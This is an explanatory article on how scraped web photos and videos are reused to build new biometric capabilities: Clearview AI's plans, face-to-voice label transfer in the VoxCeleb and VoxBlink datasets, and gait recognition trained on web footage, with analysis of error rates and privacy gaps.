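# How Scraped Data Collected for One Purpose Is Used for New Biometric Capabilities

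## What a scraped collection contains and how it can gain new uses

Biometric systems recognise people, or estimate things about them, from bodily signals such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. Developers need recordings of many people to build these systems, and much of that material comes from the web. A program copies photos, videos or sound from websites and stores them as a scraped corpus, usually without anyone asking the people who appear. Whoever builds the corpus has some use in mind, often face search, but the files remain available. Someone may later use them to recognise voices or walks, or to estimate mood, age or health, possibly without any review. This raises the question of whether rules should apply to the corpus, the models that developers train on it, or each use.

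Clearview AI, a New York company that sells face search to police and other government agencies, described plans of this kind in a 55-page investor presentation in December 2021. A recipient shared it with reporters, and The Washington Post described its contents in *Facial recognition firm Clearview AI tells investors it’s seeking massive expansion* (2022). Clearview told investors that it held more than 10 billion facial images, up from 3 billion in early 2020, and was adding 1.5 billion a month. It claimed to be on track for 100 billion within a year, about 14 for every person on Earth. At the stated monthly rate, it would have added only 18 billion over that year, so the target depended heavily on the $50 million the company was trying to raise.

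Clearview's plans went beyond face search. The company said it had already developed systems for recognising licence plates and for "movement tracking". It was developing or researching camera software to spot guns and drugs, systems to recognise people by how they walk, fingerprint scanning from a distance, and software to work out from a photo's background where it was taken. The list did not include voice. Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's founder and its chief executive at the time, told the newspaper that these technologies were at various stages of research and development and that the company had not sold or deployed any of them.

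The reporters found no details in the document on how the systems worked, if they worked at all. Fundraising documents deserve some skepticism anyway, and Airbnb, Lyft and Uber, whose logos Clearview had included, all said they had no plans to work with it. The list still shows which extensions a company with such a corpus thought worth advertising. Clearview's rival Corsight also showed investors a 2021 roadmap with gait recognition, "facial cues" based on voice, and a project to construct a face from DNA, according to Biometric Update's *Future forensic biometrics directions revealed in new patent, investor presentation*.

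Nearly five years later, the results are narrower than the plans. Clearview now advertises more than 70 billion images, fewer than it had promised for the end of 2022. No Clearview gait or voice product seems to have reached the market. *Clearview AI*, the trade outlet Biometric Update's running list of its stories on the company, mentions none in its headlines up to October 2026, or in an earlier version that goes back to April 2025. Government purchases also suggest this. The February 2026 contract with US Customs and Border Protection, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* records at $225,000, is for facial recognition and access to more than 60 billion images. Research inside the company might not appear in headlines or contracts.

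The extension that Clearview did build gathers more information from a face match without reading any new bodily signal. In September 2026 WIRED reported on InquiryIQ, a prototype that takes the result of a face search and looks on the web for the person's aliases, addresses, employers, social-media accounts and associates. Lacsina, relaying WIRED's account in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, wrote that the tool works from names, locations and demographic details, looks for connections between scattered pieces of information and organises the findings for an investigator. Clearview says that it is still testing InquiryIQ, has not released it to police and would require a human to verify the output. Verification matters because, if the face match is wrong, the tool may gather accurate information about the wrong person.

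### How a match works

A modality is the kind of bodily signal a system uses, such as face, voice, gait or fingerprint. Developers distinguish three tasks for any modality. Biometric verification checks whether two samples come from the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Biometric identification finds out who someone is by comparing one sample with many stored ones, as when a police officer uses Clearview. Trait inference estimates something about a person, such as emotion, age or health, and can do so even if nobody knows the person's name.

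Verification and identification usually rely on embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers, typically a few hundred, into which a trained model turns a face, a voice or a walk so that a computer can compare samples. Developers train the model on many samples, with labels for which ones belong to the same person, and adjust it until samples from one person give similar lists and samples from different people give dissimilar ones. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b*, treated as arrows in space:

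s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. The system reports a match whenever the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen.

In its 2021 ruling against Clearview, Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, described how the company applies this. A crawler collects photos of faces, along with the address and title of each photo's web page and any other metadata the site has not stripped out. A model computes an embedding for every photo, and Clearview stores that too. When an officer uploads a picture, the system compares its embedding with the stored ones and shows thumbnails of similar photos, each with a link to its source. The officer then clicks through to the page, which usually gives the person's name, so the system can lead to a name without holding a list of names. Australians who wanted to opt out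 of the results had to send in a photo, and Clearview made an embedding from it and kept that permanently to block future matches.

Any threshold trades false matches against false non-matches. In an invented example, a developer tests a verification system on ten pairs of samples from the same person, which score 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.77, 0.73, 0.69, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.42. Ten pairs from different people score 0.65, 0.48, 0.40, 0.35, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.11 and 0.05. Real scores overlap in the same way.

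| Threshold | False rejections (same person, no match) | False matches (different people, match) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.50, both error rates are 10%, which is the system's equal error rate. Researchers like this measure because it reduces a system to one number, and lower is better. The system can still be run at other thresholds. A bank worried about fraud would choose one nearer 0.70 and accept more complaints from genuine customers.

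The equal error rate is a poor guide to identification because the number of false matches grows with the number of images searched. Suppose a system falsely matches one in a million pairs of strangers. That is very safe for checking one passport holder against one passport photo, but searching 10 billion stored images would return about 10,000 images of the wrong people. An operator can raise the threshold and miss more true matches, or show only the closest candidates and leave the decision to a human. A weaker modality with a 5% false match rate would return half a billion wrong images from the same search, though it could be useful for picking one person out of a dozen. The claim that a system "can recognise people by gait" is therefore incomplete without the number of people it has to choose among.

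### Three routes to a new use

The holder of a scraped corpus can give it a new capability by running a different model over the stored files and saving the output as a new field. Clearview's idea of inferring location from a photo fits this pattern. A face matcher does not use the skyline behind a face, but a location model does, and the crawler copied the skyline along with the face. Reading licence plates and estimating age or emotion work similarly. The holder does not need to revisit any website or contact the people in the pictures, and outsiders are unlikely to notice. The holder does need to have kept the original photos, since an embedding preserves mainly what helps to tell one face from another.

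Some new uses need no new processing. The OAIC found that Clearview's patent applications described using its face search to learn about someone the user has just met, such as through business or dating, to control access to buildings and devices, and to pay out social benefits. Clearview told the regulator at the time that it served only government customers, for law enforcement and national security. Ton-That made clear to The Washington Post that such a limit could change, saying of the company's published principles, "If those uses change, the principles will be updated, as needed."

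A scraped collection can also be used to find more data. Each of Clearview's photos comes with the address of a page that may give a name, an employer or the names of friends. Police1's *Clearview AI*, a listing for police buyers, carries sales text in which the company offers source imagery as a way to uncover "associations, relationships and hidden networks". InquiryIQ automates this process. Clearview has also tried to add records from elsewhere. 404 Media's *Facial Recognition Company Clearview Attempted to Buy Social Security Numbers and Mugshots* cites court records showing that the company spent nearly a million dollars trying to buy 690 million arrest records and 390 million arrest photos, some of which included social security numbers and email addresses. The new information comes from outside the photos, but the collector can use the photos, or the names they lead to, to find records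 and match them to people.

For biometrics, the important version of this is label transfer, which uses a system for one modality to automatically attach names or categories to data in another. A face system that recognises somebody in a video can label the voice on the soundtrack, if the person on screen is the one talking. Nobody has to listen to the recording and write down who is speaking, which is otherwise the labour-intensive part of building a voice dataset.

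Finally, a company can train a model on scraped images and then sell or share the model without the images. Whoever receives this pre-trained model can use it as it is or adapt it, for instance by retraining only the final part of the network on a small set of faces with known ages. In February 2022, Ton-That said that Clearview had not decided whether to sell to commercial buyers. That May, Clearview AI announced Clearview Consent, which offers its face algorithm to businesses for checking an identity document before someone opens an account, preventing fraud or checking in airline passengers. The company said it would sell the product "separate and apart" from its database, which by then held more than 20 billion images and remained limited to government.

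That separation is real, but it leaves out where the algorithm came from. Ton-That explained in Biometric Update's *Clearview granted patent for building biometric training dataset by USPTO* that the patent was meant to protect the company's method of creating an accurate face algorithm from large public internet datasets. The consent in the product's name comes from the traveller at the check-in desk, not from the people whose photos helped to train the model. A remedy that only deleted the photos would leave the model unchanged. Regulators in several countries have ordered Clearview to delete data, and in October 2026 it was still fighting a British fine and deletion order that it said could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

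These routes could have taken Clearview only part of the way to its 2021 list. It could have obtained locations and licence plates from the photos themselves where the background or plate was visible. It could not have obtained gait, because a walk is a change of posture over time and a still photo records a single instant. Another 60 billion stills would not help unless some were successive frames of one film. Still photos do not record voices either. A sharp close-up of a hand may show fingerprint ridges, but a system would still need a store of known prints to compare them with, which a collection of faces does not provide.

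The face model also could not have filled the gap by itself. It can find a known person in a video, but someone must first obtain the video and then train a second model to measure how the person walks. In its presentation, Clearview proposed spending millions of dollars on data purchases and on engineers who specialise in acquiring data. The reporters did not say whether any of that money was meant for video.

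Unlike a collection of still images, a collection of web videos can include sound and movement along with faces. A collection of stills can also be used to build a video collection. Researchers who wanted a large collection of voices took the list of names from a face dataset and searched for videos of the same people.

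## From named faces to named voices

Until about 2017, a team that wanted a large set of labelled voices usually had to recruit people and record them. *Benchmark Dataset Dynamics, Bias and Privacy Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research* (Rusti, Pnacek(ova) and colleagues, 2023) describes two series of American telephone recordings made this way, Switchboard and Mixer. The organisers paid participants and put the projects through ethical review, and the consortium that distributes the recordings charges companies $27,500 for a subscription. Speakers in the Wild, then the only free dataset made from broadcast or online media, had recordings of only 299 people because it was labelled by hand.

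In *VoxCeleb*, Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman (2017) eliminated both the recruiting and the hand labelling. Their lab, Oxford University's Visual Geometry Group, had already built a face dataset called VGG Face, and they used its names and face model to label voices on YouTube.

### The VoxCeleb pipeline

The pipeline began with the 2,622 names in VGG Face, which belonged to actors, sportspeople, entrepreneurs and other people who ranked high in searches and also appeared in the Internet Movie Database. The group had gathered their photos through image search to give academics data for face recognition. According to the Exposing.ai article *VGG Face*, nobody in the photos appears to have given consent or been notified.

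A program then searched YouTube for each name, adding the word "interview" to avoid sports clips and music videos, and downloaded the top 50 results, for a total of up to 131,100 videos. Next, a face detector processed every frame, and a tracker joined the detections into face tracks, each following one face through one shot.

The researchers had faces and sound but did not know whether the person on screen was the one speaking. An interview, for example, often shows the guest while the host is talking. They used a network called SyncNet to measure how well the mouth movements in each track matched the audio, and dropped tracks that matched poorly. This also removed dubbing and voice-over.

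Finally, a face model checked whether the speaker was the person named in the search query. The group had trained this model on the VGG Face photos, so it could recognize all 2,622 people in them. If the model's confidence score was high enough, the pipeline stored the audio under that person's name. This transferred the identity label from photos to a face in a video, and then to a voice.

VoxCeleb came out at 153,516 utterances, or stretches of speech, from 1,251 people. Fewer than half of the names survived, and the pipeline discarded a great deal of good speech as well. The researchers had set both checks very strictly. On standard test sets, every clip that either check accepted was correct, but the lip check accepted only 61.3% of the clips it should have accepted (a recall of 0.613) and the face check 72.6%. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, the share of valid clips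 that passed both would be

0.613 × 0.726 ≈ 0.445

or about 45%. The true share may be somewhat higher, since a dark or blurred video would tend to fail both checks and the losses would overlap. It cannot exceed 61%, the pass rate of the stricter check.

The large supply of video makes up for these losses. The average person in VoxCeleb has 123 utterances of about eight seconds each. At a 45% survival rate, producing them took roughly 276 valid clips, or 38 minutes of speech, which a few interviews would supply. A wrong label does more damage than a lost clip because it trains the model to treat two people as one, so it made sense to discard heavily when new videos were so easy to get.

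The researchers trained a network on the result and tested it on 40 people whose voices were not in the training data. Its equal error rate was 7.8%, against 8.8% for the best older method. It identified the right speaker out of all 1,251 80.5% of the time.

### From celebrities to ordinary users

Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman (2018), in *VoxCeleb2*, repeated the process with a newer face dataset, VGGFace2, which supplied more than 9,000 names and the photos used to train a new face model. They downloaded up to 100 videos per name and used a voice model trained on the first VoxCeleb dataset to find duplicate clips. VoxCeleb2 has 1,128,246 utterances from 6,112 people of 145 nationalities.

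The thresholds were looser this time because the dataset was mainly for training. Chung and colleagues checked a large part of it by hand and found very few errors, but *Who Do I Sound Like?* (Vestman, Soomro and colleagues, 2018) reports a mix-up between Tarja Halonen, a former president of Finland, and the American talk-show host Conan O'Brien.

Both datasets were limited to people famous enough to appear in a face dataset. *VoxBlink* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Wuhan University, removed that limit by using profile photos, which most platforms ask their users for. It searched YouTube with more than 2,000 common names, along with professions and themes, and kept users who had uploaded short videos and whose profile picture showed a single face. A face model turned the profile picture into an embedding and compared it with the faces in the user's videos. Lip movements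 then showed when that person was talking.

This produced 1,455,190 utterances from 38,065 users. Manual inspection found that some users were lip-syncing to someone else's voice, which rarely happens in celebrity interviews. The lips matched the sound and the face matched the account, but the voice was labeled with the wrong speaker. For a stricter version, VoxBlink-clean, the researchers compared all of each user's clips with one another and kept 18,381 people. They also collected locations for about 21,000 speakers, guessed each speaker's gender from face and voice, and identified the language with a speech model.

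The successor, *VoxBlink2* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), is nearly three times as large. It started with more than 6 million one-minute videos from users with photos of themselves as profile pictures, found with keywords in 18 languages. The finished dataset holds 9,904,382 utterances from 111,284 users. The main change was in the face check. Because a profile photo may be old, small or flattering, the researchers used it only to pick out the most similar faces in each user's videos, then trained a classifier on those faces.

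To measure the improvement, they checked a random sample of 50 speakers by hand and found 92% of the labels correct, compared with 72% for VoxBlink. If those percentages count speakers, that is 46 of 50 compared with 36 of 50, and a sample that small leaves a plausible range of about 81% to 97% for the newer dataset. At 92%, nearly 9,000 of its 111,284 speakers would have a wrong label.

VoxBlink2 labels each voice with a YouTube account, which may not show the owner's real name. Labelling by account instead of by name offers limited protection, since the profile photo used to assign the label could also be run through a face search. These users had put up a picture so that viewers would know whose channel it was, and the pipeline used it as a reference for labelling their voices.

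Mashang Consumer Finance, a Chinese lender, part-funded VoxBlink and employed three of its authors. VoxBlink2 came out of a joint platform of Wuhan University and the research institute of China Mobile, a phone company, under a project to develop a "Large Voiceprint Model for Telephone Scenarios". Research on recognising callers thus used scraped videos of people who had chosen to appear on YouTube.

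### How much of the improvement came from data

The best result in *VoxBlink2* is an equal error rate of 0.17% on the same 40-person test where the first VoxCeleb network scored 7.8%. We can roughly estimate how much of this 46-fold improvement over seven years came from scraped data and how much from other changes, because researchers twice changed the data and kept the network the same.

| What changed | Error before | Error after | Improvement |
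|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb2 replaced VoxCeleb as training data, same network (2018) | 7.8% | 5.94% | 1.3 times |
| Better networks and training methods, VoxCeleb2 only (2018 to 2024) | 5.94% | 0.606% | 9.8 times |
| Pre-training on VoxBlink2 before VoxCeleb2, same network (2024) | 0.606% | 0.340% | 1.8 times |
| Larger network, more fine-tuning and adjusted scores (2024) | 0.340% | 0.17% | 2.0 times |

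By this count, more data improved results about 2.3 times and better methods about 20 times. The division is crude, partly because large networks benefit more from extra data than small ones do. Adding VoxBlink-clean to the training data cut the error by 13% for a 34-layer network and by 22% to 29% for two 100-layer ones, so some of the gain from larger networks depended on having enough speech to train them. The test may also have changed slightly, because the list of test pairs exists in an original and a cleaned version.

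More speakers did not always help, either. The 0.340% error came from training on VoxBlink2 first and VoxCeleb2 second. When Lin and colleagues started with VoxCeleb2 and then fine-tuned on both datasets, the error was 0.674%, worse than without VoxBlink2. Training on VoxBlink2 alone gave 0.893%, although it has nearly 19 times as many speakers as the VoxCeleb2 training set. Its label errors may be part of the reason. Another reason is that the test clips are celebrity interviews, which VoxCeleb2 resembles much more closely than VoxBlink2 does.

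That closeness matters because much of the field has relied on this one test. Rusti and colleagues reviewed 671 speaker recognition papers from 2012 to 2021 and found that the first VoxCeleb accounted for over half of all evaluation use in 2020 and 2021. Many researchers tested only on the 40 speakers in its test set, who are mostly male and American and whose names all begin with E.

### Searching among many voices

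Someone with a collection of labelled voices can search it much as Clearview's customers search faces, and researchers showed this in public within months of VoxCeleb2's release. In September 2018, Vestman and colleagues at the University of Eastern Finland used a web application at a science fair to tell visitors which celebrities they sounded like. About 150 people tried it. The system compared each visitor's recording with 903,498 clips from 7,363 VoxCeleb speakers and returned the five speakers who sounded most similar, with links to their YouTube videos. The computation took about two-thirds of a second on average.

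The system was built for entertainment, but it could also identify people. The team tested it on ten new clips from each of six public figures already in the collection. It ranked the right person first for 93% of the 60 clips and in the top five for all of them. When the team played the clips through a loudspeaker and recorded them on a phone, the first-place rate was still 87%. Accuracy was close to its best with about nine seconds of speech or more. Six people is a small test, though, and the system always returned five names, even for a visitor whose voice was not in the collection.

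A practical search also has to detect when a speaker is unknown. Lin and colleagues built a test of this for *VoxBlink2*, with 60, 600 or 6,000 enrolled speakers, whose voices the system has on file. Half of the test speakers were enrolled and half were strangers. The researchers set the threshold so that the system wrongly matched a fixed share of the strangers to an enrolled speaker, then counted how many enrolled speakers it identified correctly.

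| Enrolled speakers | One recording each, 1% of strangers matched | Five recordings each, 1% of strangers matched | Five recordings each, 0.1% of strangers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 93.35% | 98.04% | 96.97% |
| 600 | 82.95% | 94.90% | 91.60% |
| 6,000 | 66.37% | 87.12% | 24.94% |

With more voices on file, the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 1%, so the system misses more of the people who are enrolled. The fall to 24.94% in the last column is so steep that it may be partly caused by label errors. If one person had two accounts, the test would count a correct match between them as a false alarm.

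The model in this experiment had an equal error rate of 1.02%, six times that of the best system, which would presumably have done better on the same test. A face model with the same type of network, run on the same videos, also got worse as the number of enrolled people grew.

Now suppose that somebody searches 100 million stored voices, about the customer base of a large phone company, with the record system at its equal-error threshold. A false match rate of 0.17% gives

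0.0017 × 100,000,000 = 170,000

wrong voices for every search, with the right one probably somewhere among them. An operator would of course raise the threshold, but the test cannot show how well that would work. It contains 37,720 pairs of clips, of which half, or 18,860, come from different people, so 0.17% corresponds to only about 32 false matches. Even one false match in the whole test would equal some 5,300 wrong voices in 100 million. Showing that a system could search a collection of that size with about one false match would take hundreds of millions of test pairs.

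The record also applies only to recordings like those in the test. In *VieSpeaker*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a standard network on VoxCeleb2 and tested it on two existing sets of Vietnamese speech, where its equal error rate was between 14.79% and 28.06%. Fine-tuning on Vietnamese recordings lowered the rates to between 5.79% and 21.41%. A different network would have changed these figures, but hardly enough to bring them near 0.17%.

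If an investigator already knows that a caller is one of 1,000 people, the same 0.17% gives fewer than two false matches, as long as the recordings are good.

### Labelling voices without faces

A rule against reusing face data, as happened in the line from VGG Face to VoxBlink2, would not have prevented all large voice datasets. The main example is *VoxTube* (Yakovlev, Okhotnikov and colleagues, 2023), from the New York voice-biometrics company ID R&D. The researchers started from the observation that many YouTube channels have one main speaker. They discarded the pictures, cut the sound into two-second pieces and computed a voice embedding for each. Software grouped similar embeddings, first within each video and then across the channel, and the largest group counted as the channel's main speaker. The resulting dataset has more than 4.4 million utterances from 5,040 speakers, labelled from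 sound alone.

VoxTube was less useful than VoxCeleb2 for recognising VoxCeleb's celebrities (an error of 2.68% against 1.36%) but better on two tests with Persian and Chinese speech. The VoxBlink paper questioned VoxTube's labels, arguing that grouping by voice alone can make mistakes that no other check catches, and that it tends to discard difficult recordings, such as those where a person sounds different from usual. A face check avoids the second problem, because a person's face looks much the same whether they whisper or shout.

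VoxTube also depended indirectly on faces. The model that computed its embeddings was trained on VoxCeleb2, whose labels came from a face model. The researchers wrote that any existing speaker-recognition model would work, and such a model could be trained on recordings of recruited volunteers, as the field did for decades. Faces were an easy way to get the first large set of named voices, and once a good voice model existed, it could label more voices without faces.

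All of these datasets date from before 2025, and more recent projects rely less on faces. *VoxVietnam* (2025) groups speakers by voice, then uses faces to remove mistakes. *TidyVoice* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026) turns recordings from Common Voice into a dataset for checking who is speaking. Mozilla set up Common Voice for speech recognition, using recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The volunteers had agreed to donate their voices, but for a different purpose.

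The VieSpeaker project goes furthest in this direction because it takes names from what people say. Software divides a recording by speaker, and a commercial language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads samples of the transcript along with the video's title, channel name and description. The model may assign a name only on explicit evidence, such as a speaker giving their own name or being addressed by it, and must otherwise return "Unknown". Voice embeddings then help decide whether two speakers with the same name are the same person, and humans decide the doubtful cases.

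VieSpeaker contains 902 hours of speech from 4,715 speakers. Pham and colleagues present working without faces as an advantage because it lets them use radio interviews, podcasts and call-in programmes. People in those settings may have thought they were fairly anonymous. A caller who gives a name on air has never supplied a photo, so rules about face data would not cover this route.

VoxCeleb is still heavily used. *Entropy-aware logistic regression for fusion of large-scale speaker recognition systems* (2026) pools nine collections with 20,065 speakers, and the two VoxCeleb datasets supply 45% of the recordings. *PhiNet* (2026), on verification systems whose decisions people can interpret, also uses VoxCeleb, as does *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026), which tests language models that accept sound. *SynTTS-Commands* (2025) used VoxCeleb for a purpose other than recognising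 people, taking its speakers as source voices for synthetic speech that trains devices to respond to spoken commands.

### Who still offers the recordings

Oxford no longer offers VoxCeleb for public download. By 2023, according to Rusti and colleagues, the Oxford group had removed the link and added a privacy notice. The group had not asked the speakers for consent and at first justified the collection by calling the videos "open-source" media. The notice instead relies on Article 14(5)(b) of the UK's data-protection law, which can exempt researchers from telling people they hold their data if doing so would take disproportionate effort. Rusti and colleagues questioned whether this exemption should cover voice data for speaker recognition, given the technology's military and surveillance uses. *VoxTubeS* (Zhang, Lu and Yamagishi, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the site no longer distributes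 source media or identifying metadata.

Another university, KAIST in Korea, still provides much of this. Its *VoxCeleb* page gives the web address of every YouTube video with the timestamps of the utterances, and visitors can request the sound and video files. The page describes the dataset as available for research under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which does not itself limit use to research. The licence text, Oxford VGG's *VoxCeleb Dataset*, states that copyright stays with the owners of the videos. It covers attribution, redistribution and warranties, but not the speakers' consent or biometric use.

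VoxTube uses only videos that their uploaders had released under a Creative Commons licence, so its copyright position is stronger. The licence lets others copy and adapt a video, but the uploader may not have expected anyone to build a voice embedding from it, and a guest in the video may not have agreed to anything. ID R&D asks for contact details from people who want the dataset and will delete a channel's metadata at the owner's request, but deletion helps only owners who know that the dataset exists.

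Zhang and colleagues tried to solve the problem by replacing the voices. They made seven synthetic versions of VoxTube's English recordings, each keeping the words and background noise but changing how the speaker sounds. They tested whether a voice model could link these versions to the originals, using 30 utterances from each of 1,000 speakers. With the unaltered recordings, the model picked the right person essentially every time. That result is something of an upper limit, because VoxTube's labels are based on voice similarity and odd-sounding recordings had already been removed.

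The synthetic versions cut the linking rate to between 1% and 17.5%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The most private version was useless for research because a verification model trained on it had an error of 44.71%, close to chance. The version with the 17.5% linking rate best preserved the data's usefulness. A model trained on it had an error of 8.86%, compared with 4.75% for one trained on the real voices.

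## From video to gait and body shape

The interviews behind VoxCeleb mostly show people sitting, but plenty of other web video shows people walking, and a person's walk can also help identify them. Gait recognition works at distances where a face is only a few pixels wide, and it doesn't require the person to cooperate or know about the camera. It is harder to build from scraped data than voice recognition because it depends on much more than the walk itself.

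### How a walk becomes an embedding

In a gait system, one model finds each person in every frame of a video and links the detections into a sequence per person. A second model then usually reduces each detection to a silhouette, a small image in which the person is white and everything else is black. Some systems instead extract a skeleton, often the positions of 17 points such as the elbows and knees, or fit a three-dimensional model of the body.

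A neural network turns the sequence into an embedding. *Learning Gait Representation from Massive Unlabelled Walking Videos* (Fan, Hou and colleagues, 2022) describes a fairly typical design. The network computes features for each silhouette, keeps the strongest value of each feature across all frames, cuts the result into 16 horizontal strips from head to foot, and produces a list of numbers for each strip. The system then compares these lists with those from stored walks. This design ignores the order of the frames, so it captures the set of shapes a body passes through but not the movement between them. Later networks such as DeepGaitV2 also combine neighbouring frames.

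A single photo is not enough to capture gait, because a full cycle of left and right steps takes about one second, or 25 frames of ordinary footage.

Researchers usually report rank-1 accuracy, the share of test walks for which the most similar stored walk belongs to the right person. This measures how well a system identifies people who are already on file.

Body shape can contribute a good deal to these scores, depending on the footage. *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that use silhouettes with systems that use only skeletons, which carry posture but no outline. On the Gait3D test set, the best skeleton system scored 38.1%, while DeepGaitV2, which uses silhouettes, scored 74.4%. On another test set, GREW, the same two systems scored 77.4% and 77.7%.

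Silhouettes carry so much information about body shape that anything altering the outline, such as a long coat that hides the legs, makes identification harder. On SUSTech1K, an outdoor test set, DeepGaitV2 identified 83.5% of normal walks, 46.3% when people had changed clothes and 27.3% at night. Camera angle also matters, because a walker's legs visibly open and close from the side but barely separate from the front. One of Fan and colleagues' models, trained without identity labels, identified 99.5% of laboratory walks when the two recordings being compared came from the same angle, and 42.0% when matching a front view to a side view.

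People walk differently on different surfaces, taking shorter steps on ice and lifting their feet higher in long grass. It is hard to tell from current test sets how large this effect is. SUSTech1K separates eight conditions, including umbrellas and uniforms, but not surfaces. Gait3D was recorded by 39 cameras in one supermarket, according to *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026).

### A million walks without names

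Labels are the expensive part of a gait dataset. An annotator can judge whether two face photos show the same person, but can hardly do so with two silhouettes. Fan and colleagues therefore built GaitLU-1M, a gait dataset without labels. Two of the researchers also worked for Watrix, a Chinese company that sells gait recognition.

The researchers searched the web for the word "walking" with the names of 16 large cities, from New York to Cairo, and collected the top 100 videos for each. They dropped 221 videos in which nobody appeared in the first two minutes, leaving 1,379 that averaged about half an hour. Software tracked the pedestrians, discarded those mostly hidden by other people, and converted the rest to silhouettes and skeletons. This produced 1,035,309 walking sequences, or about 750 per video.

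The researchers crawled these videos for gait data from the start, so they were not reusing an old corpus. The purpose changed when they took videos that the uploaders had presumably posted to show viewers a city. The passers-by had not agreed to either use.

To learn without labels, the network took two separate clips from the same walk and adjusted itself until their embeddings were similar to each other and different from those of other walks. The training minimised

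L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the two clips of one walk, the sum covers the first clip's similarity to a clip from every walk in the training batch, and τ is a constant. L approaches zero when a clip resembles its partner much more than it resembles anyone else. The method treats every sequence as a different person. That is reasonable for videos from different cities, but a tracker that loses a pedestrian behind a bus and finds them again would count one person as two.

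When training did not push the model's representations of different walks apart, accuracy on normal laboratory walks fell from 75.0% to 43.4%, because two strangers filmed from the same angle look more alike than one person filmed from two angles.

The table compares the result with that of GaitSet, an established gait network trained on labelled walks. It also gives the result after Fan and colleagues then trained their own network on labels.

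| Test set | GaitSet, with labels | GaitLU-1M only, no labels | Fan and colleagues' network, labels only | Same network, GaitLU-1M then labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B (laboratory, normal walking) | 95.8% | 83.3% | 94.0% | 97.8% |
| Gait3D (supermarket) | 42.6% | 24.7% | 54.2% | 63.6% |
| GREW (public area) | 48.4% | 16.6% | 55.9% | 61.7% |

The web videos thus did not replace labels well, but they reduced how many the network needed. After pretraining on GaitLU-1M, it needed only about a fifth of Gait3D's labelled people, or half of GREW's, to match its results with all the labels and no pretraining. These results are from 2022, and DeepGaitV2 has since surpassed them on both Gait3D and GREW.

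Fan and colleagues deleted the original videos and links, and they distribute only silhouettes and skeletons. Users must apply for access, use the data for non-commercial research, and promise not to identify anyone. Deleting the colour video is the strongest of these protections, since a silhouette has no face to match. The team will also delete a walking sequence if someone identifies it and supplies evidence. This opt-out is much weaker, because few people could find themselves among a million numbered silhouettes and the dataset's users have agreed not to identify them.

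### Gait from a general image model

A gait system can also use web images that nobody collected to study people. Meta trained DINOv2, a general-purpose image model released in 2023, on 142 million pictures, mostly from the web. It was meant for tasks such as classifying images or estimating depth. *BigGait* (Ye, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses it in place of silhouette and skeleton extraction models, which need costly hand-labelled training data.

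BigGait passes each colour frame through DINOv2, and further layers remove the background, transform the features and smooth out fine texture. An improved version of GaitBase, an older gait network, then produces the embedding, according to *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), which uses BigGait in a larger system. This last stage still has to learn from labelled walks.

On CCPG, a set of about 16,000 sequences from 200 people who change clothes between recordings, BigGait reached 87.2%. DeepGaitV2 reached 83.3% from silhouettes and the original GaitBase 75.5%. When people had changed their whole outfit, BigGait scored 82.6% and DeepGaitV2 78.6%. Some of BigGait's gain may come from hair, skin and sometimes faces rather than gait, because these are visible in the colour video it starts from.

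The successor, *BiggerGait* (2025), improved on this approach by combining features from several of the image model's middle layers, with less gait-specific design. *Attribute-Centric Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Gait Understanding* (2026) instead replaced the general model with one trained to recognise attributes of a walk. DPGait now has the highest score on CCPG, 92.7%, using skeletons and points on the body's surface rather than general features.

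DINOv2 was trained on still images, so it could not have learned from them how anyone walks. It learned to separate a leg from a coat and a coat from a wall, and the rest of the system learned from labelled gait videos which differences distinguish people.

### Accuracy outside the laboratory

Researchers have nearly solved CASIA-B, a widely used laboratory test in which 124 people walk past cameras at 11 angles. *MHRGait* (2026) reports 97.2% accuracy for normal walks on a reprocessed version of the dataset. The other figures below are the highest in a November 2026 comparison by Lin, Huang and colleagues.

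| Test set | Footage | People in the dataset | Rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B, normal walking | Laboratory | 124 | 97.2% |
| CCPG | Controlled, with changes of clothes | 200 | 92.7% |
| SUSTech1K | Outdoors, eight conditions | 1,050 | 87.8% |
| Gait3D | Supermarket cameras | 4,000 | 85.6% |
| GREW | 882 cameras in a public area | 26,345 | 85.8% |

The gap between laboratory and real footage has narrowed considerably since 2022, when the record on Gait3D was Fan and colleagues' 63.6%. The newest scores still overstate how well the technology works, partly because clothing varies little in Gait3D and GREW, as *BarbieGait* (2026) points out. On SUSTech1K, where researchers test clothing separately, *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports only 64.8% for changed clothes, though this is well above DeepGaitV2's 46.3%.

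The other problem is that each system in the table was trained on footage from the same source as the test footage. Lin, Huang and colleagues also tested their system on footage from sources not used in its training.

| Trained on | Accuracy on the same source | Accuracy on other sources |
|---|---|---|
| SUSTech1K | 85.6% | Gait3D 26.3%; CCPG with changed clothes 15.0%; CCPG with a bag 52.1% |
| Gait3D | 81.6% | SUSTech1K 47.3%; CCPG with changed clothes 15.0%; CCPG with a bag 83.8% |
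| CCPG | 86.4% | SUSTech1K 31.4%; Gait3D 28.8% |

In the Gait3D row, the same model found the right person 83.8% of the time when the difference was a bag but only 15.0% when it was a new outfit, which suggests that much of what it had learned was the shape of people's clothes. DPGait, which led on CCPG, scored 14.3% when it was trained there and tested on SUSTech1K. Anyone who ran a gait model on an existing video archive would get results closer to those in the right-hand column than the middle one, unless they had labelled walks from that archive to train on.

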